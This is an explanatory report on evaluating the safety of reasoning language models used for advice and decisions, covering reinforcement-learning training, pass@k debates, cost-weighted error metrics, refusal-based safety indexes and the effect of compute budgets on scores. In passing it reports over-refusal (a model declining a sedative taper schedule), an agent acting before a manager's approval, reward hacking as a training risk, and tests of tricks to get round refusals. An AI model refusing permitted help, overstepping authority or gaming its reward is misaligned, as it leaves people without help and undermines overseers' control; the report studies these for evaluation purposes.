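# Evaluating the safety of AI models that reason, plan and advise on decisions

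## How language models came to reason, plan and give advice

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a huge body of writing, after which it can answer questions, draft documents and write software. Until late 2024, nearly all such models were text generators, which start on the answer immediately. A reasoning model is a language model trained further, mostly by reinforcement learning (training by reward), to work through intermediate steps before it answers. The text of those steps is called its reasoning trace or chain of thought. The leading models of 2026 are all reasoning models, and people now ask them for advice as well as text.

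Evaluating the safety of such a model means finding out how often its answers are wrong or harmful in a particular use, and what happens to the people who act on them. A high score on a mathematics test provides some evidence of this, but how much depends on how the model acquired its abilities. This section starts with the older training, which reasoning models still share with text generators.

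### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The mathematics, as *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) sets it out, is the chain rule of probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

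$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Developers train a model by running it on real text and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody enters facts or rules of grammar. The token "Paris" gets a high probability after "The capital of France is" because people usually continue the sentence that way.

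To answer a question, the software runs this prediction in a loop. It feeds the question to the model, gets the probabilities for the first token of the reply and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It then adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, stopping when the token drawn is a special end marker. A model that has had only this training, called a base model, may follow a question with more questions, because many web pages do. Developers therefore turn it into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and human ratings of replies.

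A language model does about the same amount of computation for every token, whether the token is a comma or the answer to a long sum. If it has to answer 17 × 24 with only the number, it must do the whole multiplication in one or two passes. If it can first write "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68", only an easy addition remains, because everything it has already written is part of the input for the next token.

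### From prompts to rewards

In 2022 researchers found that prompting alone could make a model reason in steps and give better answers. Some put worked examples in the prompt, and others added the sentence "Let's think step by step". At the start of 2025 most models still reasoned this way only when prompted, according to *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, a review of that year by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Prompting is limited because the steps imitate the way people write out solutions, and the model hasn't been trained to favour steps that lead to a right answer.

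OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first well-known model trained this way. It beat GPT-4o, the company's previous model, by 43 percentage points on a competition mathematics test. McCoy, Yao and colleagues noted in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) that OpenAI had disclosed little about the method beyond its use of reinforcement learning on chains of thought, and that users could see how long a chain was but not what it contained. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, for anyone to download. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes its training and is the best public account of how a reasoning model is made.

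The method needs questions whose answers a program can check. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), software can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, run a program against unit tests, pass a step of a theorem to a proof checker, or run a plan for controlling a network through a simulator. DeepSeek used about 26,000 mathematics questions, along with sets of coding, science and logic problems. It left out mathematical proofs because at the time it had no good way to check them.

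DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, from its own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using rewards alone and no worked examples. The model generated 16 attempts at each question. A template required it to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A checking program scored each attempt 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A second reward of equal weight went to attempts that followed the template, but neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

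The next step turns these rewards into a training signal. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization, which compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If the rewards in a group of *G* attempts are $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of attempt *i* is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and leave the template reward aside. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage rises to +3.87. Rare successes count for more. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the question teaches the model nothing, which will matter further on.

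The update then somewhat raises the probability of every token in attempts with a positive advantage and somewhat lowers it for every token in the others. A cap limits how far one batch can move any probability, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. Because every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, the update reinforces a confused passage in a successful solution as much as a clever one. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, describe the procedure as a version of an old arrangement, in which one program generates candidates and another tests them, with the tester's verdicts compiled into the generator.

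DeepSeek ran this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students, R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer out of 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. The replies also changed in two ways that nobody had asked for. They grew much longer, and at one stage of training the word "wait" suddenly became frequent, usually just before the text went back over an earlier step. Some of the gain in accuracy came from having more room to write, since accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt.

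R1-Zero's reasoning built on material already in its base model's training data. DeepSeek acknowledges that this data included a great deal of mathematics and code, with reasoning traces, and some web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. The released model, R1, involved more human input. Because R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, DeepSeek had annotators rewrite a set of them in a natural conversational style, used a language model to produce thousands more like them, and trained on the results before further rounds of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the same examination. Its traces tend to use "I", where R1-Zero's used "we" or no pronoun, because DeepSeek chose that style for the product. DeepSeek wrote that the vivid reasoning style mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and warned that such patterns might lead users to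 trust the model more than they should.

For someone who wants a model's advice, the most relevant part of the R1 paper may be its account of training on tasks that no program could check. To judge helpfulness, DeepSeek trained a second model on 66,000 pairs of better and worse replies and used its scores as the reward. It used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training on it risked reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in a way the designer did not intend. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, lists reward hacking among the open problems. The method was strongest where an answer key existed, which is not the case for decisions such as whether to take a job or start a treatment. A 62-point gain on AIME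 is therefore weak evidence about a model's advice on either.

### Reasoning as standard, and models that act

Other developers took up the approach quickly. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that R1 had been influential among researchers in 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl work on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence for governments. Later in 2025, they wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that developers of all major general-purpose models were using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. They found the clearest gains in fields where a program can verify the answer, as expected from how the training works.

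Models also began to act through tools. R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator when it was released, but its successors could. A model that uses tools over many steps to work towards a goal is called an agent. The software around it, called the scaffold, passes the model's commands to the tools and feeds the results back as text, so the model is still predicting the next token. The full record of one attempt, including the reasoning, tool calls, results and final answer, is called a trajectory. Mistakes by a model that only generates text generally do no damage until someone reads them, but an agent's mistakes can do damage before then.

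In December 2026, the strongest models available to the public are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 above GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The best model that anyone can download is China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that it trails the best closed models by about three months.

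### Decision support

Decision support, in which a person uses a system's output to choose an action but makes the final decision, is much older than language models. Computer aids to medical decisions date from the 1950s, and in 1959 Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted described in the journal *Science* how a computer might combine symptoms and probabilities to help a physician reach a diagnosis. Unlike aids of that kind, which dealt with one narrow question using rules their builders could read, a language model accepts any question in ordinary words and has no readable rule for its answer.

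A study of messages sent to ChatGPT on consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025 gives a rough idea of how much people use language models for decision support. United Nations University reports that 49% of the messages were "asking", 40% were "doing" and 11% were "expressing". Asking, in the study's definition as quoted by Harvard, means seeking information or advice to support a decision, while doing means requesting a finished piece of work. Among work messages, doing was more common than asking, at 56%. A language model classified the messages, and the asking class must include many questions that didn't bear on a decision, so 49% is probably too high for decision support in the strict sense, though the share is still large for software that most people think of as a writing tool.

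### A change of kind or of degree

OpenAI announced o1 as "a new level of AI capability" and restarted its model numbering at 1 to reflect this. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) also distinguishes language models from "large reasoning models", which seem to differ fundamentally in architecture, operation and capability. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* likens the change to psychologists' distinction between quick pattern recognition and slow, deliberate thought. Planning tests provided evidence for a break between the two kinds of model. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) reported that successive models had made slow progress on their set of planning problems before o1 scored far higher than all of them, though still well short of a full score.

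The opposing view is that nothing fundamental has changed, because the system still predicts text, with more computation per answer and better training, and its steps only look like deliberation. Kambhampati, a co-author of that planning study, also led the position paper against calling the steps "thinking". Kambhampati and colleagues point out that when R1-Zero wrote that it had reached an "aha moment", the only thing that changed after the word "aha" was that the model had one more token in its input.

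This disagreement affects how evaluators should test reasoning models. If the models are a new kind of system, the known failures of text generators are a poor guide to them and the tests need rebuilding, which is what *Planning in Strawberry Fields* calls for. If they are the same kind of predictor as earlier models, they should still have the old weaknesses in milder form, and evaluators already know where to look. The two views lead to different predictions, so they can be tested.

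If reinforcement learning creates new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that its base model never solves, however many tries it gets. If the training only makes good answers more likely, the base model should catch up when both get more tries. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is right. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base and trained versions of several open models on mathematics, code and images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics set, the base version of a 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses could produce that pattern, so the team manually checked solutions to the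 hardest problems in another set. Of 25 such problems that the base model had answered correctly, 24 had at least one properly reasoned solution.

A later experiment suggests that training needs to change only a small share of a model's token choices. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a small base model and its trained counterpart on 120 AIME problems, where they scored 10.0% and 19.3% respectively. The researchers let the base model write, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. These substitutions affected about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35%. These results fit the second view well, but the trained model had to run at every step to show where its choice differed, so it also determined where to intervene,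 and a single substituted token can redirect everything written after it.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) respond in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the ceiling arises when every attempt in a group fails. Every advantage is then zero, so ordinary training learns nothing from problems beyond the model's reach. They selected problems at that edge, trained the model briefly on a teacher's worked solutions to a few of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that the limit can shift, but the new solutions may have come from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had already found that copying a stronger model extends what a weaker one can do.

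Some of this disagreement is about words. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a base model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will succeed 35% of the time. Measured by pass@1000, the problem was already within the base model's reach, but a user who asks only once would see a system that almost always fails become a useful one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues on roughly these lines that better single steps add up to new abilities. Success on a single attempt is what matters for decision support, since a person who needs advice can seldom tell which of 256 answers is right. These experiments used fairly small open models. Outsiders cannot repeat them on the closed models that lead in late 2026, because the comparison requires the base model.

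A second prediction is that a text predictor will be affected by features of a task that should make no difference. Decoding a simple cipher, in which each letter has moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet, takes the same procedure whatever the message. A system that follows the procedure should therefore do equally well on likely and unlikely sentences, while a text predictor should do better on likely ones. McCoy and colleagues found that o1-preview decoded 92% of messages in the most probable group and 47% in the least probable. But the model had little of the trouble that text generators tend to have with rare versions of common tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words about as well as from the first, and did worse on rare versions only when the problems were harder. o1-preview dates from 2024, and current models may score near 100% on such ciphers, in which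 case the test would need harder items to reveal a difference. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports a related weakness in models trained to imitate R1. Their choice of strategy correlated more with irrelevant wording in the question than with the structure of the problem, and a different first word could change both the length and the accuracy of the reply.

One way to test whether a model's written steps work as deliberation is to train it on wrong steps and see whether it gets worse. Kambhampati and colleagues describe such a test with small models that learned to find paths through mazes. The training examples included the steps of a standard search algorithm, and in some runs the researchers swapped them around, so that each maze came with the steps for a different one. Models trained only on swapped steps found paths about as well as models trained on correct ones,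 and accuracy dipped only when the two were mixed. So intermediate text can help even when it doesn't mean what it appears to mean. This doesn't show that R1's steps are equally meaningless, because general models, unlike the maze models, are trained on millions of real explanations. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes the weaker claim that rewarding only final answers doesn't ensure that the steps affect them.

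An evaluator can also check the length of the trace, even when the developer hides the text. Deliberation should take longer on harder problems, and DeepSeek reports that R1 uses fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones. The maze models did not follow this pattern on problems unlike those in their training. Given an open field with no walls between start and goal, they often wrote extremely long traces and still failed. McCoy and colleagues could see only the token counts for o1-preview, which were higher for improbable messages than for probable ones, although the cipher was no harder to undo.

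## Defining the decision, the model's role and the cost of error

An evaluator starts by identifying the decision that somebody will make with the model's help, and how much of that decision the model takes over. The same mistake may be harmless in one setting and very harmful in another, so experiments on ciphers, mazes and mathematics can show how models differ but not whether a particular model is safe enough for a particular use.

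### Drafting, recommending, planning and acting

The treasurer of a small charity that is short of cash could have a model draft a letter asking the bank for an overdraft, recommend whether to borrow or to pay a supplier late, propose a six-month recovery plan, or log in to the bank account and make the payments. The same model could do all four tasks, and much of the text it produces could be the same, but it can fail in different ways in each.

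| Role | What counts as a failure | Who can catch it | Is it reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting text | The letter contains a false figure or an offensive passage | The treasurer, by checking it against the accounts | Yes, until the letter goes out |
| Recommending a choice | The charity had a better option than the one ranked first | The treasurer, given some knowledge of the other options | It depends on the choice: a signed loan is harder to undo than a late payment |
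| Proposing a plan | A step is impossible, comes too late or relies on income that never arrives | The treasurer before starting, or whoever carries out each step | Only for steps that nobody has taken yet |
| Acting | The model pays the wrong account, or pays twice | An approval step or a spending limit; failing that, whoever reads the next bank statement | Sometimes, if the bank can recall the money |

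A bad recommendation is harder to spot than a drafting error, which is usually visible on the page. Every sentence in a bad recommendation can be true, so the treasurer has to know something the text leaves out to see what is wrong with it.

The treasurer also needs time to review the model's advice. American medical regulation treats such time as part of what separates advice from a decision. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the current policy of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on decision software for clinicians. Such software escapes regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, it informs a clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it, and the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble,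 but the rules apply if the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The law firm Covington explains in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that the agency draws this distinction because a clinician making an urgent decision may be unable to review the basis for the recommendation. If a person formally has the final say but has no time to use it, an evaluator should classify the model as making the decision in practice.

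Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence on how often a person could step in when a model acts. It covers 998,481 tool calls by agents running on the company's models. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% (about 8,000 calls) looked irreversible, such as an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones, where a mistake is presumably harder to notice. Anthropic's own model classified each call separately, so the figures can't show whether a series of harmless-looking steps added up to a harmful one.

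### What tests of passages leave out

Most safety tests grew out of concerns about text generators. According to *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), early researchers measured how readily models produced toxic text. Later benchmarks checked whether models refused dangerous requests, and some also checked whether they refused harmless ones that looked dangerous. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) is a typical set of five benchmarks covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception.

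Such tests need little more than the request and the reply. To judge advice, an evaluator also needs to know the person's other options, circumstances and goals.

These tests miss cases where a model ranks a wrong option first. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a medical benchmark built from questions that doctors had sent to specialists. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended giving the next infusion more slowly and with protective drugs, and warning her that a worse reaction was likely. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the infusion and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and the grader found no errors in that answer. Gemini's reply was careful in tone, and a toxicity filter would not have flagged it.

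A model can fail by omitting an option as well as by getting one wrong. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) reports results for 30 models at successive stages of treatment. During the initial work-up, the models omitted 33.4% of the decisions in the rubric and got only 0.3% wrong. In staging, which establishes how far a cancer has spread, they omitted 3.1% and got 48.2% wrong. A single error rate would hide this difference, and the two kinds of error need different remedies. A checklist may help a doctor notice a missing test, but it won't correct a wrong stage.

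Refusing to answer can be a harmful omission. Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, describes a patient who has ten days' supply left of alprazolam, a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly, and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Asked for a schedule for cutting down, Claude Opus refused in all five graded replies, though it warned against stopping abruptly and suggested several ways to get a temporary prescription. When the question was worded as a psychiatrist's, it supplied a schedule all five times. Across the benchmark, Opus averaged 0.16 out of 3 for harmful statements and 0.79 out of 4 for harmful omissions. Scoring only the statements would have detected almost none of these failures. But Gringras chose cases in which caution and helpfulness conflict, and Opus graded its own replies. The alprazolam refusal is also easier to defend than the score suggests, because ten days is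 too short for a safe full taper according to the benchmark's own reference answer.

Advice can also depend on an unstated assumption. Telling someone to put all their spare cash into paying off a debt assumes that they will still have a wage next month. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, had a language model rate the safety of financial and health advice from three other models. Without information about the user, the advice scored an average of about 5 out of 7, or "safe". When the rater was given information showing that the user was highly vulnerable, for example because of low income, illness or isolation, the average score for the same advice fell to about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". Including as many as five personal details in the question did not close the gap. No panel of human experts checked the ratings, so the two-point drop is a rough figure, but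 scores fell for all three models in both fields.

The remaining two failures, misplaced confidence and the wrong objective, are easy to mistake for ignorance. Emergency triage shows how to tell the difference. An earlier study found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recognised only 48% of emergencies in a set of written cases, while sending about 10% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reran the cases on GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service, and on several others. In separate queries, they asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and for a recommendation. Given one emergency and one ordinary case, the models they compared assigned the higher probability to the emergency 95% to 99% of the time. So the models could tell which patients were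 sicker, and much of the problem lay in how high the probability had to be before the service sent someone to hospital.

That threshold follows from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability of an emergency, $c_M$ the cost of missing one and $c_F$ the cost of an unnecessary hospital visit. Keeping the patient at home costs $p\,c_M$ on average, and sending them costs $(1-p)\,c_F$. Sending them is cheaper whenever

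$$p>\frac{c_F}{c_F+c_M}$$

If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a wasted visit, the threshold for recommending a visit is a 1/11 chance of an emergency, or about 9%. If a wasted visit is ten times as bad as a missed emergency, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. A model that isn't told which mistake is worse still behaves as if it had some ratio, and Yamin and colleagues found that this default varied between models and with the amount of reasoning. When they told GPT-5-mini that a miss was five or ten times as serious, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half, with no increase in unnecessary visits. The main comparison included only 64 emergencies, and the threshold did not explain the whole shortfall. They also couldn't test the service itself, because that version was no longer available.

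Most of the models were also poorly calibrated, meaning their predicted probabilities did not match how often emergencies occurred. With a threshold of 9%, a patient whose real risk is 20% stays at home if the model estimates it at 5%, even if the model correctly ranks that patient above everyone at lower risk.

Users are unlikely to guess a model's default attitude to risk correctly. *Understanding How AI Performs in High-Risk Situations* (gHale, 2026) describes experiments at the University of Florida in which models flew a drone through a windy city, chose investments and triaged patients. A model that took large risks in one task tended to do so in the others. Human experts who read the models' decision logs without knowing which model was which often misjudged how much risk each model took.

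### What a refusal score covers

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, published on 1 December 2026, is a recent example of a score based on refusals. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that the index combines four public evaluations with one of the firm's own, which tests whether a model still refuses when a user tries common tricks to get around its refusals. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, which counts for more, and the share of harmless requests that it answers. Without the second rate, a model that refused everything would get the highest score.

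The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, including offensive hacking, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. It deliberately leaves out areas where the right response is a matter of judgement, such as bias and manipulation, and areas that depend heavily on context, such as data privacy. Sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear) and malicious tool calls are on the list for future versions. Tool calls matter because a model that writes safe text may still use its tools unsafely.

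These are sensible limits for a test of misuse, and Artificial Analysis calls the index a starting point. It also says the index should help people choose models for their own uses, but the index can help only a little in choosing one for advice. The treasurer's question about borrowing is harmless, and the index rewards a model for answering harmless requests, so a ruinous recommendation would count as much as a sound one.

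The same firm's separate Decision Index comes closer to testing advice. Artificial Analysis says one component checks whether a model's choice stays the same when the options are moved or reworded. This kind of instability is a real problem, since every model in the medical benchmark did worse when Wu and colleagues changed details that had no bearing on the right treatment. But a model that makes the same bad choice every time can still pass a consistency test.

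### Costing errors instead of counting them

A test that covers the right failures can still mislead if it treats them all as equally severe. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Yu and colleagues recommend multiplying the severity of each failure by its likelihood, as safety engineers usually do.

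Suppose an evaluator tests two models on 1,000 cases. Model A makes 50 errors, each causing a loss of 1 unit, which could be a late fee or a wasted hour. Model B makes 30 errors, of which 25 cause a loss of 1 unit and 5 cause a loss of 100 units. Model B is more accurate (97% against 95%), but its total loss is 25 × 1 + 5 × 100 = 525 units, against 50 for Model A.

If a person reviews the advice before acting on it and catches a share *r* of all errors, whatever their cost, the remaining cost is the original cost multiplied by 1 − *r*.

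| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 cases | 50 | 30 |
| Cost with no review | 50 | 525 |
| Cost if the reviewer catches 80% | 10 | 105 |
| Cost if the reviewer catches 20% | 40 | 420 |

The lower rate stands for a model whose advice is so persuasive that the reviewer seldom questions it. Following wrong advice is called overreliance, and here it quadruples the cost of the same model's errors. Both rates are invented, though researchers have measured real ones. A reviewer would have to catch more than 90% of B's errors to bring B's cost down to A's cost without review.

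The remaining cost also depends on which errors the reviewer catches. A reviewer who catches 80% of B's 30 errors misses six. If all six are minor, the remaining cost is 6. If they include all five severe errors, it is 501, almost as much as with no review. An evaluator should therefore measure the catch rate separately for severe errors.

The figure of 100 is a judgement, but the comparison between A and B doesn't depend on its exact value. Without review, B costs more than A whenever a severe error costs more than 5 units. Wu and colleagues weighted mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24, and using 24 for a severe error would give B a cost of 145, still nearly three times that of A. They chose those weights because the resulting model rankings were stable, so an evaluator shouldn't read them as estimates of how much worse one harm is than another.

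A larger problem is that severe errors are rare. If B's true rate of severe errors is 5 in 1,000, a test of 100 cases has about a 61% chance of containing none, and B would then probably look like the safer model.

### A specification to fill in

An evaluator can write down these choices before running any tests. Here is an example for the charity, with the model in the recommending role.

| Item | Entry |
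|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to borrow, pay a supplier late or cut spending this month. The treasurer decides, with two days to check the advice |
| User | A volunteer with no training in accounting, who may not think to mention that a grant is about to end |
| Alternatives | The three options above, plus an appeal to donors, asking for more information, and doing nothing |
| Worst error | Recommending a loan that the charity can't repay. The trustees put its cost at 100 late fees. They can stop it only before signing |
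| Compared with | The treasurer's decisions on the same cases without the model |

The verdict on a model's safety can depend on the alternative it is compared with. Wu and colleagues found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Doing nothing scored 37%, worse than every model. Doing nothing is a relevant comparison for a patient who can't get an appointment, but a weak one for somebody who could see a specialist next week. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that evaluators should measure how much adding the model improves the safety of the whole system of people and software.

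For the charity, that means costing the treasurer's unaided decisions in the same way. Suppose treasurers working alone would make 60 minor errors and 2 severe ones in 1,000 such cases, at a total cost of 260. Using Model B would reduce that cost to 105 if the treasurer caught 80% of its errors, but raise it to 420 if the treasurer caught only 20%.

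## How the computing budget changes a test result

The charity example gives each model a single error rate, but a reasoning model's error rate varies with how much work its operator lets it do. The four most important settings are how many tokens the model may use, how many attempts it gets, whether it gets feedback when an attempt fails, and which scaffold it runs in. Inference compute is the computing power a model uses during a task, and evaluators usually count it in tokens.

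The computing budget used to matter less. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the security company Irregular both tested models on hacking tasks with much larger budgets than usual. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), many older models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly made the test more expensive. Leading models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens.

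### One long attempt or many short ones

An evaluator can use extra tokens in series or in parallel. In series, one attempt runs for longer, so the model can check its work and revisit mistakes. In parallel, the model makes several independent attempts at the same task.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* succeeds is

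$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 5% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. An evaluator who allowed only one attempt would probably conclude that the model can't do the task.

Evaluators rarely know the success rate for a single task, only the average over a benchmark, and putting that average into the formula gives too high an answer. Suppose a model averages 5% on 100 tasks. If its success rate is 5% on every task, 50 attempts at each should solve about 92 of them. If it succeeds half the time on 10 tasks and never on the other 90, the average is still 5%, but 50 attempts at each solve only 10. A failed first attempt suggests that the task is one of the 90, so a second attempt is more likely to fail too.

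Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the formula gives an upper bound whenever success rates differ. In the data they examined, attempts at the same task were close to independent, so the score fell below that bound almost entirely because some tasks were harder than others. These differences in difficulty also determine how fast the score rises. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that a benchmark score will keep rising slowly over a very large number of attempts if enough tasks have success rates just above zero.

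Current models show the same pattern. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 29 game-programming tasks, or 37.9%, on the first attempt. If each attempt had an independent 37.9% chance of success, the model would solve 76% of the tasks at least once in three tries and 5% all three times. It actually solved 62.1% at least once and 34.5% all three times.

A person or program must also pick out the attempt that worked. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a language model up to 250 attempts at fixing each of a set of real software bugs. The share it fixed rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, and the projects' own unit tests identified the good fixes. Mathematics word problems had no such check. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share for which an automatic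 method chose a right answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. One of the methods tested was a majority vote. Bay and Yearick explain that a vote settles on the model's most common answer, so when that answer is wrong, more attempts only make the vote more certain to choose it.

For someone like the charity's treasurer, who asks once and acts on the reply, the useful number is the share of tasks the model completes in every run. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in 100 simulated workdays, with another model playing their colleagues. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest setting, completed 84.0% of the tasks at least once in three runs, 68.2% on a single run and 50.0% in all three. A best-of-three score counts one of its tasks, rearranging a television schedule, as solved, although in two of the three runs the agent sent an advertiser an offer of a new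 slot before the sales manager had approved it.

### What AISI found when it raised the limits

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how scores change over a wide range of budgets. Their main experiment at AISI ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench, tasks at a computer's command line
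- SWE-Bench Pro, changes to real software projects
- FrontierMath, expert-level mathematics
- Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions from many subjects
- the hard part of HealthBench, conversations about health that a grader scores against doctors' criteria

They added earlier AISI results on two hacking benchmarks, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks. No benchmark had results for more than 10 models.

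Each trajectory had a limit of 5 million to 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. The paper describes these limits as one to three orders of magnitude above the usual defaults, although the highest limits already in use for the two software benchmarks were not far below them. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, the software in the main experiment replaced the earlier part of the running record with a summary written by the model whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. The model could submit up to 999 answers per trajectory, but a guard program stopped it if it kept submitting the same one. With feedback, the model learned after each submission whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned; without feedback, it learned only that the answer had been saved. Each model produced five trajectories per task in each condition,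 and each trajectory got credit for its best submission.

The table shows the average gain over the largest budget in common use. The last column shows that gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Largest usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Gain in points | With feedback | Without feedback | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | about 9 |
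| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | about 1 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.9 | 11.4 | about 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 15.5 | 8.3 | about 6 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | about 0.1 |

TerminalBench shows almost no gain only because its budget rose by little more than a third. Per tenfold increase in budget, its score rises nearly as fast as FrontierMath's. *More compute, more capability*, AISI's summary of the research for general readers, gives a gain of about 25% on software tasks because it measures from a starting point of 1 million tokens. The FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam averages have margins of error of 11.0 and 10.4 points, almost as large as the gains, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems.

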